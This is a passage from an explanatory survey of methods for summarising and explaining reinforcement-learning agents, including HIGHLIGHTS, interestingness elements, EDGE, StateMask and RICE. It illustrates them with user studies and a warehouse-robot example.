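| Correct choice of agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Selecting clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved object naming with or without saliency maps, and it improved the choice of agent when there were no maps. Saliency maps did not significantly improve either task. They may have helped people choose between agents from random clips (p = 0.062) and describe strategies in their own words (p = 0.088), mainly by showing that the agents focused on the area around Pac-Man. But most participants with maps didn't mention them when explaining their answers.

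Septon and colleagues replaced saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into the amounts the agent expects from different kinds of reward. A saliency map may show that an agent is paying attention to a ghost, but not whether it is trying to eat the ghost or escape. A bar for each kind of reward shows this more directly. Septon and colleagues put the bars beside still images because Huber and colleagues' results suggested that explanations are hard to follow on video.

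In one study, 127 people judged agents in a highway driving task and 159 judged agents in Pac-Man. They had to decide which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, or whether it was indifferent between them. Reward decomposition produced most of the gain in accuracy. It helped in both environments, while HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips only in Pac-Man. Combining reward decomposition with HIGHLIGHTS was no better overall than combining it with randomly chosen states.

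Combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition may have helped people judge agents whose preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with both methods judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward decomposition on random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% for random clips. In Pac-Man, one agent only slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills. Both groups that saw HIGHLIGHTS states recognised this about 30% of the time, compared with 20% or less for the others. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time, so the Pac-Man result suggests that HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate, but no better than chance.

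These studies disagree about which component matters partly because they asked different questions. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars almost give the answer when the question is what an agent prioritizes. They also suggest that the highway allowed too little variety in behaviour for the choice of clips to make much difference. For example, a driver's preference for the right-hand lane may be just as visible on an empty road as in a near miss.

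In a later study, *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) showed every participant five still images per agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Some participants could also see a slightly altered version of each image, meant to make the agent choose a different action. The altered images roughly doubled the average score for identifying what mattered to the three agents, from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3. They did not help people choose the right agent for a given goal or make them more satisfied with the explanation. In separate tests, only 46% to 59% of the altered Pac-Man images changed the agent's action as intended, so people seem to have learned something from the altered images even though they were fairly unreliable.

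### What can a viewer conclude from five clips?

Clips are more useful for choosing the better of two agents, which requires only a rough impression of each, than for deciding whether a robot is safe to leave alone near a staircase. That decision depends on what the robot does rarely, and clips are much less informative about rare behavior.

Suppose the robot backs towards the stairs on 1 trip in 200. If trips are independent of one another, the probability that 50 recorded trips contain no example is

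(1 − 1/200)⁵⁰ = 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

With the 50 runs that Amir and Amir used, there is a 78% chance that the behaviour would never occur, so no summary of those runs could show it. At 40 trips a day, the robot would still do it about once every five days.

Recording more runs is easy in a simulator and makes the behaviour less likely to be missed. About 600 trips give a 95% chance of recording it at least once. Septon and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of each Pac-Man agent, and that many trips would reduce the chance of missing it to less than 1%. But the summary still has room for only a few clips. The 1,000 trips would include about five examples, and at least one would have to outscore nearly everything else the robot did to be shown, which is unlikely if the robot doesn't recognise the danger.

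An inspector who watches 50 complete trips and sees no fault can be 95% confident that the fault occurs on fewer than about 6% of trips. Someone who has watched five selected clips can't draw even this weak conclusion, because they haven't seen the rest of the recording.

Random clips at least let the viewer estimate how often faults occur. If five of them show no fault, the viewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 45% of such clips contain one. This bound is valid but too loose to be of much use. Clips selected for their high stakes allow no such estimate, because the selection determines how often dramatic events appear. They can show that the agent behaved in a certain way at least once, in a situation like the one shown. A single clip of the robot rolling over the edge therefore proves that this can happen, even if five other clips show it turning away.

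### Dramatic moments look common

High-stakes clips can exaggerate danger as well as conceal it. In 50 trips of 300 steps, a single 40-step incident takes up 0.27% of the recording but a fifth of a five-clip summary, which is 75 times its share of the recording.

Participants in the Pac-Man experiments sometimes judged an agent by a single incident. One viewer chose the 400-run agent partly because a ghost had caught the other agent at least once. The choice was right, but ghosts also catch good agents, so a similar clip in the better agent's summary might have led the viewer to the wrong answer.

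In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) list information that would help here. They want a global explanation to cover how a system works and how well, including what it can't do and where people shouldn't use it. For explanations of single decisions, they ask whether the explanation gives the system's confidence and how far the explanation generalizes. A clip summary could meet some of these requirements with a caption such as "seen on 2 of 50 trips", which would correct viewers' impression of how often the event happens, and a note that no recorded trip included a blocked aisle. Judging by the Pong study, viewers might otherwise ignore that gap.

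### Testing understanding instead of asking about it

Many studies ask participants whether they understood an explanation or were satisfied with it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings record opinions and can't establish whether an explanation works. They recommend tasks with a correct answer, but each has a weakness. Predicting the agent's next action is easy to score, but the answer may be easy to guess and reveals little about behaviour over hundreds of steps. Identifying the agent's overall goal covers a longer period, but researchers have to train several agents with different, known goals. Predicting the next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge, covers an intermediate period, but researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's actual sub-goal.

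Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the goal test with Ms. Pac-Man agents they had trained to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people tried to identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation, answering four questions for each kind. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

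| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The videos did best, which is encouraging for clip-based methods, although this method selects videos by similarity to the current situation instead of by stakes. People still found some goals hard to tell apart. They recognised the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time and often thought it was after energy pills and ghosts.

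Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers with it were barely better than chance. They felt they understood the reward forecasts least, yet their accuracy with them was second best. Confidence was a better sign of a correct answer for some explanations than for others. Participants were confident or very confident in 271 of their 400 answers about videos, and 57% of these were correct. For descriptions of the next action, they were this confident in 220 answers, and only 28% of these were correct.

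Experimenters can also test whether people's judgments hold in situations they have not watched. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava, then decided whether to keep its updated policy. One measure counted a choice as right only if the chosen policy scored higher on average across 18 starting boards. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They judged the updates better after watching demonstrations on a board where the old and new policies' scores differed most, particularly if the update had made the agent worse. To measure trust, the experimenters asked participants whether to play the next game themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus that depended on the score.

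Studies still use ratings alongside such tasks. *ReShap* (2026) asks participants to predict an Atari agent's action from a readable version of its policy, then to watch paired clips of the original and readable policies and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. The predictions can be checked against a correct answer, while the ratings can show whether people trust the two policies equally but not whether either policy deserves that trust.

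Tests with people are slow and expensive, and several of the studies above had only 20 to 40 people per group. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines whether AI models that handle both text and images could stand in for human participants. Across 26 comparisons from four human studies, the models were less likely to rank two conditions wrongly when the human results differed by a large amount. Such models might therefore help researchers discard clearly bad explanations early, but they would be less dependable for small differences, such as the possible benefit of adding saliency maps to clips.

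## Which informative events does a measure of stakes miss?

Suppose the warehouse robot gets lost among the shelves and rolls back and forth for 200 steps before it finds the right aisle. It loses 0.1 points with each wasted step, so the gap between its best and worst actions never exceeds 0.2. HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the whole detour, although it loses the robot 20 points in total and a manager would want to know about it.

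Sequeira and Gervasio look for events like this one, which they call interestingness elements, a term borrowed from data mining. They find them by combining the agent's value estimates with counts of how often it visited each state, took each action there and moved to each next state.

### Counting visits and choices

The simplest elements are the states that the agent visited most and least often. Frequent states show its routine, but rare ones are harder to interpret. The agent may not have explored that part of the environment, the environment may seldom produce the situation, or the agent may have learned to avoid it after a very bad experience.

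A second pair of elements depends on how consistently the agent acts in a state. Sequeira and Gervasio measure this with normalized entropy, written ξ. They apply the entropy formula that Huang and colleagues used to the share of visits on which the agent took each action. They then divide the result by ln N, where N is the number of actions, so that it runs from 0 for complete consistency to 1. For a robot with four actions, 100 visits to each of three places might give:

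| Place | How often the robot took each action | ξ |
|---|---|---|
| One-way door | 98, 2, 0, 0 | 0.07 |
| Fork between two equally long aisles | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Lost among the shelves | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.92 |

In their experiments, Sequeira and Gervasio counted a state as certain if ξ was at most 0.1 and uncertain if it was at least 0.85. By this standard, the robot is certain at the door and uncertain among the shelves. Huang and colleagues looked only for low entropy, but high entropy is just as useful here because it shows where the agent needs more training or a person's help.

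The counts can cover training as well as later runs, which helps reveal situations that were hard to learn. But a state can then look uncertain just because the agent mostly visited it early in training, when it was still trying actions at random.

### From a low point to a high point

A state is a local minimum if its value is no higher than that of any state the agent has moved to from there, and a local maximum if its value is no lower. The dead end of an aisle is a minimum, since every way out brings the robot closer to the bench. The last position before the bench is a maximum. The junction beside the staircase has by far the highest stakes in the warehouse, but it is neither a minimum nor a maximum, because turning left leads to a slightly higher value and backing up leads to a slightly lower one.

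Minima show how the agent copes with trouble, whether it caused the trouble or was unlucky. Maxima show what the agent has learned to seek, which may not be what its designer intended.

To show how the agent gets from one to the other, Sequeira and Gervasio look for the likeliest sequence from a minimum to a maximum. They draw a graph with states as points and observed moves as arrows. A move's probability is the chance that the agent picks the action multiplied by the chance that the action leads to that next state. They then search the graph with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths. (It finds the likeliest path if each arrow's length is the negative logarithm of its probability, since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities.)

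If the agent could reach several maxima, the clip ends at the one with the highest product of path probability and value. Suppose one maximum has a value of 90 and the agent reaches it with probability 0.5, while another has a value of 60 and a probability of 0.9. The products are 45 and 54, so the clip ends at the second. This rule makes sense only for positive values. If every value is negative, a lower probability gives a higher product, so the rule favours unlikely paths.

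For summaries with several clips, they prefer the most extreme examples of each element and then enforce variety. When a new candidate would take the summary over its limit of k clips, they keep the k clips with the highest value of

(largest distance between two clips) × (smallest distance between two clips).

If the limit is three clips and four candidates lie at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on some scale, the rule drops the clip at 0.1. The remaining clips have a largest distance of 1 and a smallest of 0.5, which gives a product of 0.5. The next best choice, dropping the clip at 0, gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, this rule doesn't weigh a clip's importance against its novelty. It also depends heavily on how distance is defined. Sequeira and Gervasio used the difference in game score in their experiment, so almost identical scenes from different stages of a game count as far apart,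 and quite different scenes at the same score count as identical.

### Three frogs with different problems

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these elements with Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs one at a time across a busy road and then over a river, where they jump from log to log to reach lilypads on the far side. A level is complete when two frogs have reached lilypads, and the cars and logs then speed up. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, if the frog falls into the river or drifts off the screen on a log, or if 100 moves run out before the level is complete.

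Three agents trained for 2,000 games each. They saw only the kind of object in each of the four directions. An agent earned 5,000 points for a lilypad and normally lost 200 for a death.

- The "optimized" agent had settings tuned for good play. It could see cars up to 60 pixels to either side and 40 pixels ahead or behind.
- The "high-vision" agent could see cars 140 pixels to either side and 120 ahead or behind. This was a handicap, because the agent couldn't tell a distant car from a near one and became too cautious.
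- The "fear-water" agent had the same eyesight as the optimized one but lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what a lilypad was worth. Its Q-values also started at 0 instead of 5,000, which gave it less reason to explore.

Over another 2,000 games, the trained agents performed as follows:

| Agent | Average level | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
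|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

An expert can get some hints about these problems from the elements. The optimized agent's maxima were states in which the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad. None of the fear-water agent's three maxima had a lilypad ahead. In the state it valued most, the frog stood at the edge of the screen with water in front and a car behind. The high-vision agent was especially uncertain about going forward near the left edge of the road, where it couldn't see cars that were about to enter.

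### What viewers believed

To find out what non-experts would learn, Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and kept the answers of the 77 who passed basic checks. They prepared eleven kinds of summary. Six had four clips of a single element, and three mixed the two extremes of a pair, such as two maxima and two minima. Another had one clip of each of the six elements, and the last was a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum. Each clip lasted about five seconds, and a sequence could be up to four times as long.

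Each participant saw six of the eleven kinds, with videos of all three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that participants would think they were human. For each player, participants marked the parts of the board where it spent most of its time and the parts where it needed practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

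The table below shows how far participants' relative ratings of the three agents were from the agents' actual relative performance. The distance is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the greatest possible mismatch. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the ratings for advanced levels with the average level reached, and the ratings for needing help with the number of lives lost.

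| Clips shown | Mismatch on reaching advanced levels | Mismatch on needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain decisions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain decisions | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain decisions | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and rare situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
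| One clip of each element | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who watched clips of frequent situations judged accurately which agents could reach high levels but were very wrong about which needed help. Clips of rare situations had the opposite effect. People judged both well from a summary with two clips of each kind, which was no longer than the other summaries.

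Showing only bad moments misled people. Clips of minima made the three agents look about equally poor, so viewers underrated the optimized agent and didn't notice how much worse the fear-water agent was.

The case against showing only good moments is weaker, since clips of certain decisions did well on both questions in the table. But these clips failed when people had to say where the high-vision agent spent its time. The mismatch was 0.70 for maxima alone and for certain decisions alone, 0.33 for maxima mixed with minima, and 0.14 for certain mixed with uncertain decisions. Uncertain decisions alone did best, at 0.04. This agent's main fault was lingering on the road, which a clip of a frog about to reach a lilypad doesn't show.

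More variety wasn't always better. The summary with one clip of each element did poorly, and people felt least confident after it. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that so many kinds of moment confused viewers, and that the clips of rare and uncertain situations made the agents look worse than they were. People felt most confident after the single sequence, which also gave them a fairly accurate idea of the agents' relative ability. The difference in confidence between these two summaries was significant, although the kind of summary had no significant effect overall.

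Some of the study's other scores are hard to interpret because of how it defined the right answers. For the question about where an agent needed practice, the study counted as correct the regions where the agent died, excluding lives lost by running out of moves. The fear-water agent never entered the river, so it never died there. A viewer who sensibly answered that it needed practice in the river would have been marked wrong, and this agent's mismatch on the question was high for every summary, from 0.44 to 0.80. Excluding lives lost by running out of moves also leaves out 70% of the lives that the high-vision agent lost.

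The study shows that the choice of element affects what people believe, and that the best choice depends on the agent and the question. It can't show whether these elements work better than HIGHLIGHTS, because none of the eleven summaries used the gap between Q-values.

### Events in games that never repeat exactly

Counting visits is practical in this version of Frogger, where the optimized agent visited only 348 distinct states. An agent that sees a detailed picture of a battlefield may never see exactly the same state twice, so explaining its behavior requires other measures. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) describes five that work with neural networks, and *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) adds stochasticity and familiarity. Each measure gives every time step a score between −1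 and 1, using only what has happened so far, so the scores could also trigger alerts to an operator during a run.

| Measure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| Value | The state's value, rescaled across all recorded runs |
| Confidence | The normalized entropy of the policy's action probabilities, reversed so that 1 means complete certainty |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the value has been rising or falling over the last few steps |
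| Incongruity | The difference between what the agent expected and what it got |
| Riskiness | The gap between the best and worst Q-values or, without Q-values, between the two highest action probabilities |
| Stochasticity | How widely the results of the same action in the same state may vary, according to the agent's own predictions |
| Familiarity | How closely several separately trained models agree about what will happen next |

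Incongruity is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the previous state. Suppose the robot is in a state with a value of 98, takes a step with a reward of −0.1, and finds a trolley in its way, so the new state has a value of only 90. With no discounting, the result is −0.1 + 90 − 98 = −8.1, which the method then divides by the range of rewards in the task. On an ordinary step towards the bench, the value rises by 0.1, which offsets the reward of −0.1, and the result is 0. The trolley therefore stands out even if the robot has only one sensible way to respond.

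Goal conduciveness would help find the robot that is lost among the shelves. The robot's value hardly changes for 200 steps, so the score stays near zero when it should be positive.

Riskiness is the only measure on the list intended to capture stakes, but it doesn't really measure them without Q-values. It is then based on the gap between the two highest action probabilities, and a large gap shows that the agent clearly prefers one action, not that the alternatives are dangerous. Sequeira and colleagues expected this version of riskiness to be close to confidence, and when they sorted their agent's runs into seven groups, the average scores for the two never differed by more than 0.13.

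### Sorting whole runs

That agent played a combat scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. It commanded all the units on one side and had to destroy an enemy building at the top of the map. On the way, it could capture a factory to get tanks or a starport to get Banshees, which are aircraft that the building's defenders couldn't shoot down. The agent destroyed the building in 36% of 1,000 runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

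Sequeira and colleagues grouped these runs using only the interestingness scores. They compared runs with dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences even if similar events happen at different speeds, and then merged similar runs step by step. They settled on seven groups. In the most successful group, the agent captured the starport and used the aircraft to destroy the building. In three others, it captured the factory and then let the tanks wander. Average goal conduciveness in those three groups was between 0.00 and 0.02, and average confidence was negative.

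Much like the lost robot, the wandering tanks fail without a dramatic moment. No single order matters much, so a search for high-stakes decisions could easily miss the problem, but it is obvious from the scores over a whole run.

Sequeira and Gervasio used IxDRL to apply a similar method to Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They treated each life as a run and compared average scores. One of the five groups contained 63 identical runs, in which the agent lost the ball near the right-hand edge after 166 steps, so a single clip could represent them all. Fourteen groups scored best on a standard measure of how well the groups were separated, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose five because the group sizes were more convenient.

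### What made the agent hesitate?

An unusual score shows when something happened but not what caused it. Sequeira and colleagues flagged scores far outside the usual range for each measure. For example, in one StarCraft run, the agent's normally high confidence in its orders to the aircraft dropped suddenly at about step 85.

To find the cause, they described every time step by 529 readable features, such as the health of each army and its distance from the target. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict each interestingness score from these features. They then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by estimating how much each one pushes it above or below the average, taking into account how the features work in combination.

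At step 85, the main factors were that the aircraft had stopped attacking the building and turned away, and that the ground troops had started to fight enemy infantry. Sequeira and colleagues watched the replay and concluded that the aircraft, which usually attacked the building alone, had been drawn into helping the troops. They suggest keeping ground troops out of fights once the agent has aircraft, or changing the rewards so that it learns this, but they didn't test either.

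Applying the same method to all the runs shows what generally affects a score. The agent's value estimates depended most on its distance from the building and other enemies, the health of both armies, and whether it was attacking the building.

SHAP explains the decision trees' predictions, not how the agent's own network works. If two features usually change together, the trees may rely on one while the agent responds to the other. The trees also predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity poorly, so Sequeira and colleagues left both out of the analysis. Neither their study nor the later work on IxDRL included a test of the results with users. IxDRL is meant for experts who design agents.

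### Places the agent has to pass through

Some events matter because of where they lie on the agent's route. Suppose a doorway connects the storage room to the packing room. Turning back there delays the robot by only a couple of steps, so the range of Q-values is 0.2, as in any aisle. But the robot can't deliver a parcel without going through the doorway.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* calls such places strategic states. Its method finds the most likely path between every pair of states when the agent follows its policy. It then groups the states into clusters, so that those connected by likely paths tend to be together, and counts how many of the most likely paths out of a cluster pass through each state. If the storage room has 50 positions and the packing room 30, all 49 × 30 = 1,470 paths to the packing room from the other storage room positions pass through the position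 just inside the doorway, while none pass through a position in a far corner.

The method selects states with high counts one at a time and penalizes choosing two that a likely path connects. The paths depend on the trained policy, whereas older research on bottlenecks used random movement through the environment. A door that the robot never uses might therefore be a bottleneck but not a strategic state.

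In a grid of four connected rooms, the method's clusters matched the rooms almost perfectly, and it picked the doors as strategic states. In larger games it can't cover every state, so it covers only those within a few moves of a starting position, such as eight moves in a small version of Pac-Man. The Pac-Man results were fairly stable. Removing three pieces of food from the starting board moved Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by an average of 0.63 squares.

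The researchers also asked people to work out whether a Pac-Man policy was trying to eat food or hunt the ghost. After removing apparent duplicates, the researchers had 32 responses, each with ten questions about strategic states and ten about a visual version of VIPER's decision rules. People were significantly more accurate with strategic states. They marked fewer than 5% of these explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% for the decision rules. The study didn't include clips chosen by Q-values, so it doesn't show whether strategic states would also do better than high-stakes moments.

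A list of strategic states doesn't show which ones must come before others. Saulières describes a method by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) that summarizes a policy as a partially ordered set of landmarks, or milestones that the agent seeks to reach. For example, the robot must pick up a parcel before it goes through the doorway, and go through the doorway before it reaches the bench. If it also needs to scan a label and collect a key card on the way, but can do these in either order, the summary would leave their order open.

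## How can key moments be found from outcomes alone?

A company that buys a warehouse robot may have recordings of the robot's trips and know how each one ended, but have no access to its Q-values. The company can still look for the steps that decided the result. It could train a model to predict a trip's final reward and check which steps the prediction depends on, or make the robot act randomly at certain steps and measure how much the reward changes.

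### Predicting the result of a run

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, use a prediction model that needs only the states, actions and rewards of recorded runs. It works in three stages:

1. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence in order, turns each step's state and action into a list of numbers, h. A small network turns the list for the last step into another list, e, which describes the whole run.
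2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, assigns each step a single number, f. The model ties the numbers of two steps together with strength a²k(h, h′) + b²k(e, e′), where k is close to 1 for similar lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The part with h compares the steps, the part with e compares the runs they belong to, and a and b set how much each comparison counts.
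3. The model predicts the final reward as a weighted sum, y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T, where T is the number of steps. In games that end in a win or a loss, it converts such sums into the probability of each result.

The weights explain the prediction by showing how strongly f at each step affects it. If w₂₈₀ is 3 and w₁₀₀ is 0.1, the same change in f moves the prediction 30 times as much at step 280 as at step 100.

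Every run uses the same weights, and each weight is tied to a step number rather than a state. This suits games in which events follow a regular schedule. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, for example, a humanoid robot must run past an opponent to reach a finish line, and the two always start face to face. In the warehouse, though, the agent could be at the junction at step 280 on one trip and in an empty aisle on the next, so a single weight for both would mean little. Guo and colleagues suggest also looking in each run for steps that correlate strongly with the highly weighted ones. They also tried having a small network choose separate weights for each run, but this made the explanations slightly less faithful.

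Guo and colleagues trained EDGE on 21,500 runs of Pong, and it then predicted the winner correctly in 99.9% of new runs. But accurate predictions don't guarantee a good explanation. Another model, with an attention layer that learns how much weight to give each step, was equally accurate. When the researchers made the agent act randomly at the 30 steps each model ranked highest, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points with EDGE's steps but by only 25 with the attention model's.

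A step can reveal the result without affecting it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Once the ball has passed the paddle, the result is obvious, but no action can change it.

A prediction model can also overlook a crucial step. Suppose the robot turns left at the junction on every recorded trip, and so never falls down the stairs. The final rewards then contain no evidence that the turn matters, so the model could miss the most dangerous place in the warehouse.

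### Replacing actions with random ones

An experiment can show whether an action matters. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask network, for an agent with a fixed policy. In each state, the mask network either lets the agent act as usual or replaces its action with a random one. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle.

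If η stands for expected total reward, the objective is to

minimize |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

while randomizing at least a set share of the steps. Without that condition, the network could reach a perfect score by never randomizing anything. A state's importance is the probability that the network leaves the agent's action alone.

The absolute value matters when the agent performs badly. Suppose the robot always turns right at the junction and falls. A random action would usually be an improvement, so a network trained only to maximize reward would randomize that step and label the robot's worst mistake as unimportant. StateMask's objective penalizes raising the reward as much as lowering it, so the network should not randomize that step and should instead mark it as important.

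Cheng and colleagues tested both versions on weak agents. In the board game Breakthrough, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 29% with the version that simply maximized reward, and by 13% with StateMask. The simpler version's explanations were also less faithful.

The absolute value makes training harder because the masked agent's reward can keep swinging above and below the target. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a substitute objective that, in theory, brings that reward closer to the target with each update, though training may stop at a local optimum. Across ten games with well-trained agents, the reward ended up 5.2% away from the target on average and 15% away at most.

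A weight in the training objective encourages the network to randomize more steps. Cheng and colleagues set this weight to zero in five of the ten games, including You-Shall-Not-Pass and StarCraft II. In those games, the objective does not encourage the network to randomize as many steps as it can, so the ranking depends only on how strongly training favoured keeping each action.

StateMask needs a simulator and a way to query the agent for its action in any state, but it doesn't need Q-values. EDGE can produce its weights from recordings alone. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) trains a model to predict total reward from videos, then uses masks to find the states that most affect the prediction. This tests the prediction model rather than the agent, so it can still mistake a sign of success for a cause.

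### A bonus for each random action

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the objective. At each step, the mask network receives

R′ = R + c·m,

where R is the ordinary reward, m is 1 if the network randomizes the action and 0 if it doesn't, and c is a small bonus. The network simply maximizes the total.

This works if, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Randomizing then can't raise the expected reward, so maximizing the reward also keeps it as close as possible to the original. The bonus trains the network to randomize where this has little effect on the reward.

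This example uses five steps of a warehouse trip, with a bonus of 0.3. A random action here means one of the three that the robot didn't choose. At the junction, turning left is worth 98, and the alternatives are worth 97.9, 97.8 and −500, which average −101.4. Randomizing this step loses 199.4 points on average. The other losses in the table are made up.

| Step | Place | Average loss from a random action | Bonus minus loss | Best choice |
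|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aisle | 0.2 | 0.1 | randomize |
| 2 | Aisle | 0.2 | 0.1 | randomize |
| 3 | Junction | 199.4 | −199.1 | keep |
| 4 | Narrow gap between shelves | 0.5 | −0.2 | keep |
| 5 | Aisle | 0.2 | 0.1 | randomize |

If the robot would earn 97.8 points when left alone, and the losses add up, the best mask scores 97.8 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 98.1. Never randomizing scores 97.8, and randomizing all five steps scores 97.8 − 200.5 + 1.5 = −101.2. The best mask randomizes every step except the junction and the narrow gap, so those two are the critical steps.

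The bonus sets the threshold for counting a step as critical. At 0.6, only the junction would be critical, and at 0.1, all five steps would be. A perfectly trained network would keep both the junction and the gap with a probability of 1, even though the junction matters about 400 times as much. The critical steps can be ranked only because real training stops before this point. In the RICE experiments, changing the bonus from 0.0001 to 0.01 had little effect on fidelity.

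The simpler objective cut the mask network's training time by 16.8% on average. But its central assumption fails wherever the agent makes a bad mistake, since a random action would then be better. This is a concern because RICE is meant to improve imperfect agents, and a very similar design was less faithful for weak agents in the StateMask experiments. On RICE's own eight tasks, however, its fidelity scores were close to StateMask's.

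### Testing whether the chosen steps matter

Guo and colleagues proposed a fidelity test that the later papers adapted. They take the steps that a method ranks highest in a recorded run and find the longest unbroken stretch among them. They replay the run up to that stretch, make the agent act randomly until the stretch ends, and then let it finish normally. In the form used for StateMask, the score is

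log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the size of the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the run. Higher scores are better. (The EDGE paper uses the opposite sign.)

Suppose a warehouse trip has 300 steps and the largest possible change in reward is 600 points. If three random steps at the junction change the reward by 300 points, the score is log(0.5/0.01) = 3.9. If 30 random steps change it by the full 600, the score is log(1/0.1) = 2.3. The score is higher for short stretches that have a large effect for their length, which is useful when a summary must be short. But the test covers only one stretch, so if a method picks out the door at step 100 and the junction at steps 280 and 281, the test leaves out the door. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that testing several stretches would be better.

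A simpler measure is how far the win rate falls when the agent acts randomly at the highest-ranked steps. The table shows this fall in percentage points over 500 games, as reported in the StateMask paper. LazyMDP ranks states by the gap between the best and average Q-values, much as Huang and colleagues do. An attacker could also use these step rankings to decide when to interfere.

| Game | Steps randomized | EDGE | LazyMDP | StateMask |
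|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | 63.0 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong | 30% | 71.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | 2.6 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10% | 10.5 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 30% | 37.3 | 73.6 | 74.1 |

StateMask clearly beats EDGE in all three games, but its advantage over the Q-value gap is large only in Pong. In Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shootout, StateMask and the Q-value gap are practically equal. The Q-value gap was at a disadvantage in some games because the agents didn't supply Q-values, so Cheng and colleagues had to approximate them.

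They also compared StateMask with a method that they attribute to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues. Their version ranks states by value, whereas HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap between Q-values. In the warehouse, their version would rank the last step before the bench above the junction. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about HIGHLIGHTS.

The two papers report different results for EDGE in You-Shall-Not-Pass. Guo and colleagues found a fall of 29 points after randomizing 20 of at most 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues used EDGE's published code and an agent from the same public collection, but measured a fall of only 2.6 points after randomizing 10% of steps. Twenty steps could be well over 10% of a short run, but even at 30% the fall was only 11.7 points. In Pong, where the papers used different agents, their results almost match, at 64 and 63 points.

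The test also resembles StateMask's training, which may explain some of StateMask's advantage over EDGE. StateMask's mask network learns where random actions do little harm, and the test measures how much harm random actions do. EDGE's training uses no data on the effects of random actions.

A fair test needs randomly chosen steps for comparison, because acting randomly for a tenth of a game could hurt the agent's performance wherever those steps fall. The fidelity tests for EDGE and StateMask lacked this comparison. The tests for RICE included it, and both kinds of mask network scored higher than random choice.

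Even with this comparison, the results can be hard to interpret. *Learning When to Think* (2026) studies agents that choose how much internal computation to spend on each decision. It describes an experiment that cuts computation at the decisions where an agent used the most, then at random sets of decisions of the same size. After the first changed action, the agent may reach different states, so the difference between the two results includes the effects of those states. Saving a state, changing one decision there and continuing with the same policy would isolate that decision's effect.

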